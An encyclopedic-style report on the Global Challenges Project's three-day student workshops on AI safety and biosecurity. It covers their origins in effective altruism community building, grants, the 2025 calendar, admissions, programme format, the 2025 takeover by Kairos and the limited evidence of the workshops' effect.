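# The Global Challenges Project's student workshops: format, curriculum, admissions and locations

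## From summits for student organisers to a calendar of workshops, 2022 to 2025

The Global Challenges Project (GCP) runs three-day residential workshops that introduce students to AI safety and biosecurity. It was independent until late 2025, when Kairos, a US nonprofit that finds and trains people for AI safety work, took it over. In 2026, Kairos described it as a workshop series that helps people move into careers in the two fields more quickly.

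AI safety covers technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous pathogens, including engineered ones. GCP covers both in one programme because it treats AI and biotechnology as sources of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Even a very large disaster can fall short of this definition. The Black Death killed roughly a tenth of the world's population, but according to *Global catastrophic risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, it did not obviously affect humanity's long-term potential. Disasters of that size fall under the broader category of global catastrophic risks, the term GCP's largest known funder uses.

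GCP grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. EA has groups at many universities, and its members disagree about which problems come first. Dalton (2022) wrote in *About this handbook* that they tend to favour dividing resources among several problems but disagree about how much each should get.

### Support for student organisers

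GCP first served the people who ran those university groups. Emma Abele, an early team member, had started the EA group at Brown University and worked on the movement's online courses. In an undated forum profile, she called GCP "a new meta EA org", meaning an organisation that works on the movement itself rather than on its causes. It is unclear when GCP started, but its early 2022 advertisement for internships quoted praise from attendees of a summer 2021 programme, so some of its work goes back at least that far. By early 2022 the team had four members, whom GCP listed only as James, Emma, Henry and Harry.

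GCP's best-documented event from this period is a summit for student group organisers, set for 18 to 21 April 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports EA groups, announced it in its February newsletter as a three-night event that GCP would run in association with the Centre. It was to start the morning after EA Global London, a large EA conference. Global Challenges Project's *About the Group Organiser Summit* gave the venue as Luckley Farm, in the English countryside, which attendees would reach by coach from the conference. Any active organiser or committee member of an EA student group could apply. Transport, food and lodging were free, and GCP also offered to reimburse the costs of attending the London conference, including travel and the ticket. Places were limited, and GCP intended to choose the people who would get the most out of the event, a criterion it still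 used for its student workshops three years later. The details of the summit come from announcements made in February, and it is unknown how many organisers came or whether the programme ran as advertised.

GCP had some room to grow in 2022 because the Centre for Effective Altruism closed its own programmes for "focus universities", whose groups had received extra support. The Centre named GCP among the organisations whose work for those groups it was excited about. It closed the programmes partly because of two surveys. Full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated the usefulness of the Centre's services at an average of 4.2 out of 7 and that of support from elsewhere at 5.1; organisers of groups at an earlier stage gave averages of 4.8 and 5.4. The outside scores are weak evidence about GCP, since they combine its work with a winter retreat, an online course from Cambridge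 and several other services. The Centre also thought it had divided its own activities more finely than other people's, which may have lowered its scores.

The Global Challenges Project (GCP) planned to take about ten interns for the summer of 2022. They could start in Oxford at the beginning of June and move to Berkeley with the team, or join in Berkeley in July, and all were to finish by 9 September. *GCP Summer Internship Program 2022* describes two kinds of work. Some interns would shadow a team member, for instance by helping Harry run retreats for US university groups before the academic year began. Others would work in small teams to improve GCP's teaching materials, such as its handbook for student groups. GCP promised to pay for travel, food and housing, and set aside one working day a week for interns to study EA topics of their choice.

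The interns were to live together and work from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for people whose projects aim at the long-term future. GCP told applicants they would be able to talk over lunch with senior staff of AI safety groups such as Redwood Research, and of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that would fund GCP the following March. Jemima Jones, who later joined the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, interned at GCP, but her staff biography does not include the year. How many interns GCP took in 2022 is unknown.

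GCP's teaching materials in these years covered many more subjects than its 2025 workshops, which offered two. GCP kept an online library of reading lists, mostly adapted from curricula by the EA groups in Oxford and Cambridge. *Explore sequences of EA content on the Global Challenges Library*, which announced the library, lists AI safety and biosecurity alongside wild animal welfare, alternative proteins, population ethics and moral uncertainty.

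### The turn to workshops

The stated purposes of GCP's grants changed between 2023 and 2024. The earliest known grant was $50,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund in July 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *Support for the Global Challenges Project* lists no purpose for it beyond general support. The larger grants came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $687,589 for EA community-building projects, including a summer programme for leaders of EA groups and a mentorship scheme that paired newer members of the movement with experienced ones. In March 2024 it recommended $441,000 for student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology, and in November 2024 another $496,000 for student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. The three grants total $1,624,589, of which $937,000 was for workshops.

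By the second grant, the stated purposes no longer included community building for effective altruism or group leaders. However, these purposes come from Open Philanthropy's one-sentence summaries, and the first summary leaves room for projects it did not name. GCP also stopped mentoring people on community-building projects, which is slightly better evidence of a change. It had once compiled a database of such projects for people to take on, with mentoring from its team. A listing for that database, *Take on an Independent EA Community Building Project*, said that GCP could no longer mentor anyone, and a June 2023 update described many of the ideas as out of date.

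GCP may have been running student workshops before Open Philanthropy began to fund them specifically. An undated GCP notice advertised an "Existential Risk Workshop" with a format close to that of 2025. The workshop would run for three days in Berkeley over the Thanksgiving break and was for students interested in effective altruism. Attendance was free, with travel support available. Students would examine the arguments about existential risk from AI and biotechnology and meet professionals from both fields.

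The year of this workshop is uncertain. The notice was online by April 2024, so Thanksgiving 2023 is the latest possible date. Applications closed on 23 October, which was a Sunday in 2022 and a Monday in 2023. GCP often closed applications on Sundays, as it did for the April 2022 summit and for all five of the workshop deadlines it first announced for 2025. This is only weak evidence for 2022, because GCP closed applications for its 2022 internships on a Thursday. If the workshop took place in 2022, GCP was trying out student workshops some months before it received $687,589 for community building, and the change in the grants followed a change that GCP had already begun. If it took place in 2023, it fell between the first grant and the second.

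There is little other record of workshops before 2025. The March 2024 grant implies that GCP ran or intended to run several that year, but its stated purpose doesn't include dates or venues, which remain unknown for most of the 2023 and 2024 workshops.

### The 2025 calendar

GCP published a full year's programme on 10 December 2024, five days before the first deadline. The announcement, *Apply to attend a Global Challenges Project workshop in 2025!* (LNE, 2024), listed six workshops in three cities. In the table below, "planned" means that GCP announced the event in advance but did not later confirm it in its own notices. Accounts by attendees, such as one from a Williams College student, are better evidence that a workshop took place.

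| City | Planned dates in 2025 | Application deadline | Regions eligible for travel support | Status in the organisers' notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17–20 January | 15 December 2024 | North and South America | Planned; applications open in December 2024 |
| Oxford | 28–31 March | 16 February | Europe, Africa, Oceania | Planned |
| Oxford | 11–14 July | 1 June | Europe, Africa, Oceania | Planned |
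| Boston | 10–13 October | 31 August | North and South America | Planned; deadline moved to 7 September, dates probably to 17–20 October |
| Berkeley | November, days not set | Not set | North America, South America, Oceania | Unknown |
| Oxford | 19–22 December | 9 November | Europe, Africa, Oceania | Unknown |

All five workshops with dates run from a Friday to a Monday. Both Boston workshops were originally planned to end on a US public holiday, so American students would have missed one fewer day of classes. Thanksgiving had similarly reduced missed classes in Berkeley.

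GCP planned the six workshops in Oxford, Berkeley and Boston, which makes sense for a student programme. Oxford and Berkeley are university cities, and Boston has several universities of its own, with Harvard and MIT across the river. GCP did not name a university as host of any of the workshops, so they should not be described as university events on the basis of location. Its calendar did not list venues.

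The October workshop in Boston was probably postponed by a week, to 17–20 October. A later listing, *October Workshop*, leaves out the dates of the event but gives the deadline as 7 September, a week after the original one. In the calendar, every deadline from February onwards falls exactly 40 days before the workshop begins, and 40 days after 7 September is Friday 17 October.

An entry on the movement's opportunities board, *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, shows a deadline of 1 August 2025 for a workshop in Oxford, which matches none of the three in the calendar. GCP may have postponed the July workshop or added another in September, or whoever maintained the board may have entered the wrong date.

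The last two workshops of the year, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford in December, are the most doubtful, and it is unknown whether either took place. GCP had not set days for Berkeley when it published the calendar. Topaz, who announced the transfer to Kairos, wrote that the workshops would pause and that the next one would probably be in March or April 2026.

### Travel support, price and places

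GCP divided travel support by region, apparently so that students would fly to a nearer workshop. Students in the Americas could request it for Boston and Berkeley, and students in Europe and Africa for Oxford. Students in Oceania, which is far from all three, could request it for Oxford and Berkeley.

Asia is on none of the lists. Students there could still apply, since the lists govern only who could ask for help with travel. The October workshop was listed as open to students worldwide, though the listing is labelled as AI-written and so is not strong evidence of GCP's policy. But a student in Delhi or Singapore who won a place would apparently have had to cover the airfare without GCP's help, which would have made attending impossible for many. GCP did not explain the omission in its announcement.

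Apart from travel, the workshop cost students very little. The Global Challenges Project charged $35 for a ticket in 2025, which covered catered meals and on-site accommodation for the whole workshop. The Thanksgiving workshop had been free, as had the 2022 organisers' summit, whose attendees could also claim the cost of the London conference. GCP did not explain the new charge. A small fee may make people who accept a place more likely to turn up. The $35 cannot have been meant to pay for the workshops, because three nights' lodging in Boston or Oxford costs several times as much.

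Each workshop typically had 20 to 35 attendees, according to the same opportunities-board entry that shows the August deadline. Six workshops of that size would provide 120 to 210 places a year and, with full attendance, bring in $4,200 to $7,350 from tickets. If the two doubtful events at the end of the year did not take place and the other four did, the total falls to between 80 and 140 places. The cost per place cannot be calculated from the grants because Open Philanthropy did not state what period each one covered. The $496,000 grant of November 2024 could have funded one year of workshops or two.

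## The three-day programme and the choice of participants, 2024 to 2025

Each workshop had room for only a few dozen students, and GCP expected to turn some applicants away. It told applicants not to take a rejection as a sign to stop exploring the two fields or applying for other programmes.

### Whom GCP sought

Applicants had to be students aged 18 or over who had already shown some interest in AI safety and biosecurity. In its call for the 2025 workshops, the Global Challenges Project described three kinds of people who might be a good fit: those who thought the fields worth considering but weren't sure how much priority they deserved, those who had read introductory material and wanted to talk through which problems to work on, and those already planning careers in AI safety or biosecurity.

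GCP did not ask for a technical background in any of these descriptions. Topaz said when announcing the transfer to Kairos that in-person workshops like GCP's were especially useful entry points for generalists and non-technical people. Undergraduates and graduate students could apply, according to *October Workshop*, the AI-written listing for the autumn event in Boston.

GCP looked for many of its applicants in university EA groups. In *Events Associate*, a 2025 advertisement for a contractor to help run the workshops, GCP set aside about three hours per workshop for outreach to these groups and other networks. Students who already belonged to an EA group were therefore more likely to hear about the workshops, though membership was not required.

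### From application to decision

GCP's main advice to applicants was to read introductory material on the risks from AI and biotechnology before applying, so that they could get more out of the workshop and their conversations with experts. The application took 15 to 30 minutes. GCP then read the applications, interviewed candidates and made its final choice.

It is unknown what GCP asked in the interviews or whether every serious candidate had one. According to a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, "some candidates" for a June 2026 workshop under Kairos might have a short interview. GCP may have done the same in 2025, but this listing is also AI-written.

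GCP estimated that the new associate would spend about 30 of the 47 itemised preparation hours per workshop on selection. For a workshop of 20 to 35 people, that is roughly 50 to 90 minutes per place. The time per applicant must have been shorter, because the 30 hours also covered the people GCP turned down. The number of applicants is unknown, but if there were three for each place, each would have received 17 to 30 minutes, including any interview. GCP also planned to train the associate before handing over the full review, so other staff presumably spent some time on selection.

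GCP scheduled selection for six to eight weeks before a workshop, but applications usually closed 40 days before, which is just under six weeks. An associate who kept to this timetable would have finished choosing participants before the deadline. GCP may have read applications as they came in, which could have helped students who applied early, or the timetable may have been approximate. It planned to send acceptances, rejections and waiting-list notices two to six weeks before the workshop. The same advertisement gives the dates of the autumn workshop in Boston as 17–20 October 2025, which confirms that GCP had postponed it by a week.

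GCP's stated aim was to admit the people who would benefit most given their current stage. Taken literally, this is different from admitting the strongest applicants, since a student who had read widely and already knew people in the field might gain less from a weekend of introductions than someone who had just started. But GCP also wanted its associate to assemble a "strong cohort" and reach "high-potential students".

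Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024* (2024) lists its grant for the workshops under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which suggests that one purpose was to bring more people into these fields. The student who would gain most from a workshop is often also the one who would later contribute most, but it is unknown how GCP chose when they were different people.

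### The weekend

GCP assigned all admitted students reading on AI safety and biosecurity so that those from different backgrounds would know the basics. The material it recommended to applicants included a section on existential risk. The titles of both the assigned and the recommended reading are unknown.

The workshop then took up a long weekend. GCP wanted its staff on site from 9 am on Friday until 10 am on Monday, so the three days were Friday to Sunday, with Monday morning for packing up and leaving. Staff worked from 8 am to 10 pm. Students probably had some of those hours free, but they ate and slept at the venue and could keep talking between sessions.

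GCP's schedule included "Key Sessions", "Activities" and "Field Overviews". Each Field Overview introduced one of the workshop's two subjects. GCP linked to the full schedule in its call for applicants and its job advertisement, but the order and length of the sessions are unknown. The only known session title is "Opening Session", and that session's content is unknown.

Staff led much of the programme. GCP expected the associate to start by leading the Key Sessions and Activities, except for the Opening Session, which the director presumably led. The associate could also ask to give a field overview. GCP did not require previous experience of this kind of work and asked for an interest in AI safety or biosecurity rather than expertise, which suggests that a non-specialist could lead most of the Key Sessions and Activities. GCP wanted the associate's sessions to help students clarify their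 uncertainties about careers, learn about possible paths and get to know one another.

Guests who worked in the two fields supplied more specialised knowledge. They gave talks, and staff arranged for them to speak one-to-one with students who seemed likely to benefit. The guests' names are unknown, so it is impossible to tell whether GCP invited anyone who thought the risks were overstated. Such a guest would have been useful to students still deciding what they thought.

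Participants also planned their careers in informal conversations with staff. The associate was to spend about half of the workshop on sessions, a quarter on practical work such as setting up, and a quarter with participants, suggesting resources and next steps and acting as a sounding board. Over three 14-hour days, a quarter is about ten and a half hours. Divided evenly, that would give each student 18 to 32 minutes with the associate, in addition to any time with the director and the guests.

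These details come from a job advertisement, so they show how GCP meant to divide the work. It is unknown whether GCP filled the post before Kairos took over.

### General ideas first, then one day for each subject

Kairos' *Director of Global Challenges Project*, written in late 2025 when Kairos was looking for someone to run the programme, gives the clearest description of how the subjects fitted together. It describes workshops that start with general ideas such as scope sensitivity and "taking ideas seriously", then spend one day on AI safety and one on biosecurity. For each subject, the director gives an introductory talk and guests from leading organisations give presentations, with social activities throughout. Kairos had not yet run a GCP workshop, so it was presumably describing the format it had inherited, though it may have included changes it planned to make.

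Two days on the main subjects would leave about one for the general ideas and career planning, unless GCP spread these across the weekend. The two subjects had equal time, but Kairos wanted a director with a strong understanding of the basic case for AI safety and at least some familiarity with biosecurity. GCP may therefore have needed guest speakers more on the biosecurity day, though how well its own staff knew biosecurity is unknown.

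Scope sensitivity means caring more about a problem the more people or other beings it affects. Kairos did not explain what it meant by "taking ideas seriously". In EA the phrase usually means acting on an argument one finds convincing, even when its conclusion is strange or demanding.

These two ideas are a natural starting point for a workshop on AI and pandemics. Someone whose concern grows with the number of victims will worry far more about a pandemic that could kill billions than about one that could kill thousands. Someone who also takes ideas seriously might change careers because of that worry. But the two ideas don't establish that such a pandemic is likely, or that a particular student could help prevent it, so a student could accept both and still decide to work on something else.

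A well-known experiment shows how people can fail to be scope-sensitive. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta about how much they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that covering the ponds would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The researchers found no real increase in what people would pay, even though the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

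Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* discusses two possible explanations. People may picture a single oil-soaked bird and respond to that image, whatever number they have read. Or they may be paying for the satisfaction of having done their duty, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. In another case the essay covers, the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water rose about 600-fold, but the amount people were willing to pay rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

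Exxon paid for the bird study after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when it expected the authorities to use such surveys to put a price on the damage. The company therefore stood to gain if the surveys proved unreliable, which is a reason for caution about the study's findings. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon had not influenced the choice of topics or how the team carried out the studies.

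The design is a bigger problem because each person saw only one number, and someone who reads about 2,000 birds has no easy way to tell whether that is a lot. Boyle pointed out in a foreword to the second edition that shoppers in a real market can compare the alternatives, and he cited later work in which people who could compare them responded more to size.

Desvousges and colleagues also found that the way they asked a question greatly changed the answers. In a companion experiment on oil spills, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 when the survey offered that price, but only 3% named a sum that high when they could choose their own. The bird result may therefore reflect the survey method as much as how people value birds. The researchers did not claim to know its cause.

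It is unknown whether GCP used this example in its workshops. The case for scope sensitivity doesn't depend on the example, since 200,000 deaths are worse than 2,000 regardless of how people answer a survey.

### The earlier billing as an existential risk workshop

GCP had presented a very similar weekend differently a year or two earlier. In its notice for the Thanksgiving workshop, it invited students to "think seriously about existential risk". In the call for 2025, GCP did not use that term. It named the fields of AI safety and biosecurity, and asked for an interest in those fields rather than in effective altruism. It also promised career guidance, whereas the Thanksgiving notice had offered only the chance to meet professionals and learn from them.

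The new description would make sense to a student who had never heard of existential risk, or who cared about pandemics for more ordinary reasons. It may have changed who applied more than what they learned. GCP still promised participants that they would meet others who thought seriously about effective altruism, and it wanted its associate to be motivated to apply the movement's principles. If Kairos described the inherited format correctly, a student who came for AI safety would also have had an introduction to how effective altruists compare problems.

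### An attendee's account

In *Apply for Global Challenges Project's fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*, Wyatt Smith enthusiastically described a January workshop he had attended with three other people, and encouraged fellow students at Williams College, in Massachusetts, to apply for the next one. Four experts presented their research and then stayed for hours to chat. Smith also spent the weekend talking, in groups and one to one, with people from around the world. He praised the planning and the vegan food.

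Smith did not give the year of the January workshop he attended. It may have been the one GCP planned in Boston for January 2025, but the dates he gave for the autumn event, a deadline of 8 September and a workshop on the weekend of 18 October, fit 2024 slightly better. In 2024, 8 September was a Sunday, exactly 40 days before Friday 18 October, which matches GCP's usual pattern. In 2025, the deadline was 7 September and the workshop began on 17 October. Smith could easily have been a day off, so he could have attended in January 2024 or January 2025.

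Smith's account is good evidence that guest talks and long informal conversations took place as GCP had advertised. It is weaker evidence of how participants in general felt, because he was writing to persuade others to apply and hoped that the college's EA group would send enough people to share a car again. He did not describe the sessions on general ideas or careers.

Smith's notice also shows how GCP's recruitment worked at one college. If the January workshop was the usual size, his group of four filled between 11% and 20% of the places. But the autumn deadline fell before the EA group's first dinner of the year and before a fair where it hoped to meet new students. Smith regretted that the group could not make its case in person.

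No critical account by an attendee is known. This is weak evidence that everyone was satisfied, because Smith's is the only detailed account known, and people who enjoy an event are more likely to recommend it in public.

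## The workshops under Kairos, from late 2025

On 18 November 2025, Kairos announced that it was taking over GCP. Topaz (presumably Neav Topaz, a co-director of Kairos) wrote that GCP's former leaders had accepted "other opportunities" after running a successful and cost-effective programme. Topaz did not name them or say where they had gone.

Kairos started in mid-2024 and had only three staff in January 2026. Its largest programme was SPAR, in which mentors remotely supervise part-time research on AI safety. It also ran Pathfinder, which funds and mentors organisers of university AI safety groups. It already had some experience of in-person events from running OASIS, a series of Bay Area workshops for leading organisers.

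Kairos wrote in September 2026 that it had taken over GCP "earlier this year". The takeover was announced in November 2025, so Kairos probably meant when it began work on the workshops.

### The last workshops of 2025

The Oxford workshop planned for 19–22 December almost certainly did not take place, because the pause Topaz announced ruled it out unless the plans changed again. Applications had closed on 9 November, nine days before the announcement, so some students had probably already applied.

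GCP probably did not hold the November workshop in Berkeley either. If GCP planned it for the Thanksgiving break again, it would have fallen after the announcement, during the pause. GCP could have held it in the first half of November, but that would have been its second workshop within a month, after the one in Boston, with its leaders leaving or about to leave.

That summer, GCP had still expected to continue. In its August advertisement for an events associate, it mentioned about six workshops a year and a possible 12-month renewal of the contract. But the initial contract ran for only two months from 1 September, which covered the Boston workshop but not most of November. This may have been an ordinary trial period.

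The restart seems to have come later than Kairos expected. No dates are known for a workshop in March or April 2026, and the first with known dates was in June. Staffing may explain the delay. Kairos wanted its new director to start in January but would accept someone who could work only part-time until some point between April and June.

### Kairos' reasons for taking over GCP

Kairos had built its strategy around programmes that cost little for each extra participant. Residential workshops fit that strategy poorly, because every extra participant needs a bed and meals. Kairos still thought GCP was worth having, chiefly because it could bring in generalists and people without technical training.

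In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation explained why they thought AI safety was short of generalists, by which they meant programme managers, operations staff, founders, chiefs of staff and others who run projects instead of doing research. They counted over 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and roughly seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with about 300 places.

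These counts are fairly weak evidence of a shortage, because the mix of training roughly matched the mix of jobs. The non-research fellowships had 11% to 13% of the places, and by the same post's estimate, a few hundred people work in non-research roles in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers.

The evidence from hiring is better. Kairos and Constellation reported that research vacancies attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attracted five or fewer qualified applicants, even when hundreds of people applied. They based this on their own hiring and on anecdotes from other organisations. They had an interest in the conclusion because they were also launching the Generator Residency, a three-month residency for generalists.

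Employers wanted people who were competent, committed to the mission and familiar with AI safety. Three days of talks and conversations at a GCP workshop could make students more familiar with AI safety and perhaps more committed, but would not teach them to run an organisation.

In its advertisement for a director, Kairos also argued that people at this stage had many ways to engage superficially with AI safety and biosecurity, but few programmes that offered deep engagement. It said most people had no chance to think hard about their own role unless they won a place on a competitive in-person research fellowship, and that GCP let them do so earlier, with people who knew the fields well.

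Students had some alternatives by mid-2026. *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), a weekly newsletter from AISafety.com, listed four bootcamps that ML4Good would run in England and France that September and October. Two were on governance, and people of all backgrounds could apply. But the bootcamps would last eight days, and ML4Good aimed them at people already pursuing a career in AI safety. A student who was still undecided, or more interested in pandemics, would have found GCP a better fit.

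Kairos also hoped that its programmes would supply one another with participants. Pathfinder's student groups could send members to GCP, and GCP could send people on to SPAR. The first link is plausible, since GCP already recruited through student groups. The second became less useful as SPAR grew more popular and hardly needed more applicants, though GCP could still have found it better ones. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, which meant turning away roughly nine applicants in ten.

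### The 2026 workshops

Kairos is known to have advertised workshops in three places in 2026. The table includes the spring workshop that Topaz had expected.

| Place | Workshop dates in 2026 | Application deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not announced | March or April | None known | Expected in November 2025; unknown whether it took place |
| Oxford | 19–22 June | 21 May | Advertised; probably took place |
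| Washington, D.C. | Unknown | 5 August | Advertised |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Unknown | 5 August | Advertised |

The Oxford workshop kept GCP's usual format. *AI Safety Events & Training* listed it as a new event on 14 May, a week before the application deadline. The deadline was 29 days before the workshop, compared with GCP's usual 40, so Kairos had less time to choose participants, and participants had less time to arrange travel.

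Attending may also have become cheaper. According to the same newsletter, Kairos provided travel, accommodation and meals. In 2025 GCP had charged $35 and offered travel support only to students who could not otherwise attend. The newsletter's summary is a single line, so Kairos may still have charged for tickets or limited who could claim travel costs.

The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Global Challenges Workshops (GCP)*, which has an AI-written description, gives the places and deadline for the two American workshops but not their dates. If Kairos again left 29 to 40 days after the deadline, the first workshop would have started in the first half of September. Washington was not on GCP's 2025 calendar. It is an obvious place to meet people who work on policy, but it is unknown whether Kairos chose it for that reason.

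In September, Kairos expected to have run six in-person workshops between June and November, each with about 30 people. It had increased the pace because so many well-qualified people were applying to its programmes. The Oxford workshop was presumably the first of the six. The others may include OASIS workshops as well as GCP ones, so the total of about 180 places may not all be GCP's.

The names of the 2026 speakers are unknown, as is the division of time between AI and biosecurity. The newsletter's description of the Oxford workshop put biotechnology in brackets after advanced AI, but the newsletter covers only AI safety events, so the brackets may not reflect how the workshop divided its time.

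### More staff and a wider audience

Kairos greatly expanded its plans for GCP between its two rounds of hiring. In late 2025 it wanted one director, paid $90,000 to $150,000, who would also lead OASIS and help with SPAR and Pathfinder. Contractors would arrange venues and catering. This was already a larger commitment than GCP's earlier offer of $4,000 to $5,000 per workshop for an events associate.

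In September 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its work for two years, and advertised two more workshop jobs. Kairos' *GCP Program Manager* lists a salary of $140,000 to $270,000, depending on location and experience. The manager would run two or more GCP programmes, lead their teams, try out new formats and travel 8 to 12 times a year. A workshops generalist would handle outreach and venues and help run the events. It is unclear whether Kairos hired the director or who led the June workshop.

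The two advertisements also describe participants differently. The director was to introduce "promising students" to careers in AI safety and biosecurity, while the manager would help "exceptional people" do high-impact work in AI safety, biosecurity and policy. The new wording alone is weak evidence that the intended participants changed. Kairos' *Head of Groups* advertisement, which has the same September deadline, still describes GCP as a series for promising students in Oxford, Boston and Berkeley, though that text may have been out of date, since it leaves out Washington.

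The plans that Kairos published with its funding news are better evidence of a wider audience. Kairos intended to build a workshops team to run different formats for mid-career people, people interested in biosecurity and narrower groups. It described GCP as expanding into a portfolio for "different audiences and career stages". However, no workshop for mid-career people is known to have taken place. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *2026 Global Challenges Project Workshop* describes the June event as being for university students, though this description is also AI-written.

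The addition of policy is harder to interpret, because people can work on policy in both AI safety and biosecurity, and Kairos may only have named a topic that GCP already covered. A separate biosecurity workshop would be a bigger change, because GCP had always taught the two subjects together.

Kairos had also changed its account of the workshops' purpose. In November 2025, Topaz called them an entry point. Ten months later, Kairos thought short in-person workshops were the best way it knew to move people already introduced to AI safety into full-time work. Newcomers to the field and people about to change jobs need different things from a weekend workshop, which may be why Kairos wanted more than one kind.

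### Evidence of the workshops' effect

When announcing the transfer, Topaz said that GCP cost about the same per participant as SPAR, and that Kairos believed GCP's impact on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. That range allows for up to a tenfold difference in impact.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kairos spends $100,000 on each programme, enough for 100 participants. If SPAR causes ten people to change careers and GCP causes one, GCP has a tenth of SPAR's impact per dollar, which is still within an order of magnitude. Read literally, the claim is also consistent with GCP being ten times better than SPAR, though Topaz was probably conceding that GCP might be somewhat worse.

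GCP does take much less of its participants' time. A SPAR participant who worked ten hours a week for 12 weeks would spend 120 hours, about three times the 42 hours of a GCP workshop with three 14-hour days. GCP could therefore have about a third of SPAR's effect and still do as much per hour.

Topaz wrote that the data Kairos had seen showed a strong record of motivating talented people to contribute to the two fields. Neither organisation is known to have published those data or any follow-up of GCP's participants. By September 2026 Kairos was much more confident and ranked short in-person workshops among the most effective ways to bring people into AI safety, but it gave no figures for GCP to support this.

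Kairos reported identifying around 80 people across all its programmes who later took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each case by hand. Kairos considered the count conservative. It had trained more than 1,200 people by then, so the 80 make up less than 7% of them. It is not known how many of the 80 had attended a GCP workshop.

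Even a complete list of GCP participants' later jobs would not show what effect the workshops had, because GCP chose students who were already interested in the two fields. Suppose 30 students attend a workshop and six work in one of the fields two years later. If five would have done so anyway, the workshop changed one career. This problem gets worse if Kairos now selects people closer to a career change, because more of them would have made the move without its help.

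Kairos acknowledged that it was hard to be sure what its participants would otherwise have done, but still believed its programmes were the main cause of a large fraction of the 80 moves. This was partly because many of these people had been through only Kairos programmes, and partly because of surveys before and after each programme. The first reason is fairly weak, since these people might have found another route without Kairos. Surveys are more useful for a three-day workshop, because little else is likely to change a student's plans in that time. But they can't show whether the change lasts, and people may overstate their intentions at the end of an exciting event.

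A comparison with similar people who did not attend would be much better evidence. Kairos could fill some places by lottery among applicants near the cut-off, then follow both the winners and the losers. If 180 people attended and 180 similar people did not, and the workshops raised the share entering the fields from 10% to 15%, 27 attendees would enter them, compared with 18 of the others. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Only borderline applicants would enter the lottery, so Kairos would probably need several years of workshops to get a clear answer.

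Counting career moves also assumes that the moves do good. In a comment on Kairos' funding announcement, one reader asked how Kairos would stop the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. An organiser of a university AI safety group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about making AI go well. The organiser added that training one safety researcher and one capabilities researcher would still be worthwhile, because safety is much more neglected than capabilities (work that makes AI more powerful). The first reader was not convinced. If companies can easily hire capabilities researchers but need some safety researchers to make progress, extra safety researchers could speed them up. This objection applies most directly to research training such as SPAR, somewhat to GCP's work on AI, and hardly at all to workshop students who go on to work on pandemics.
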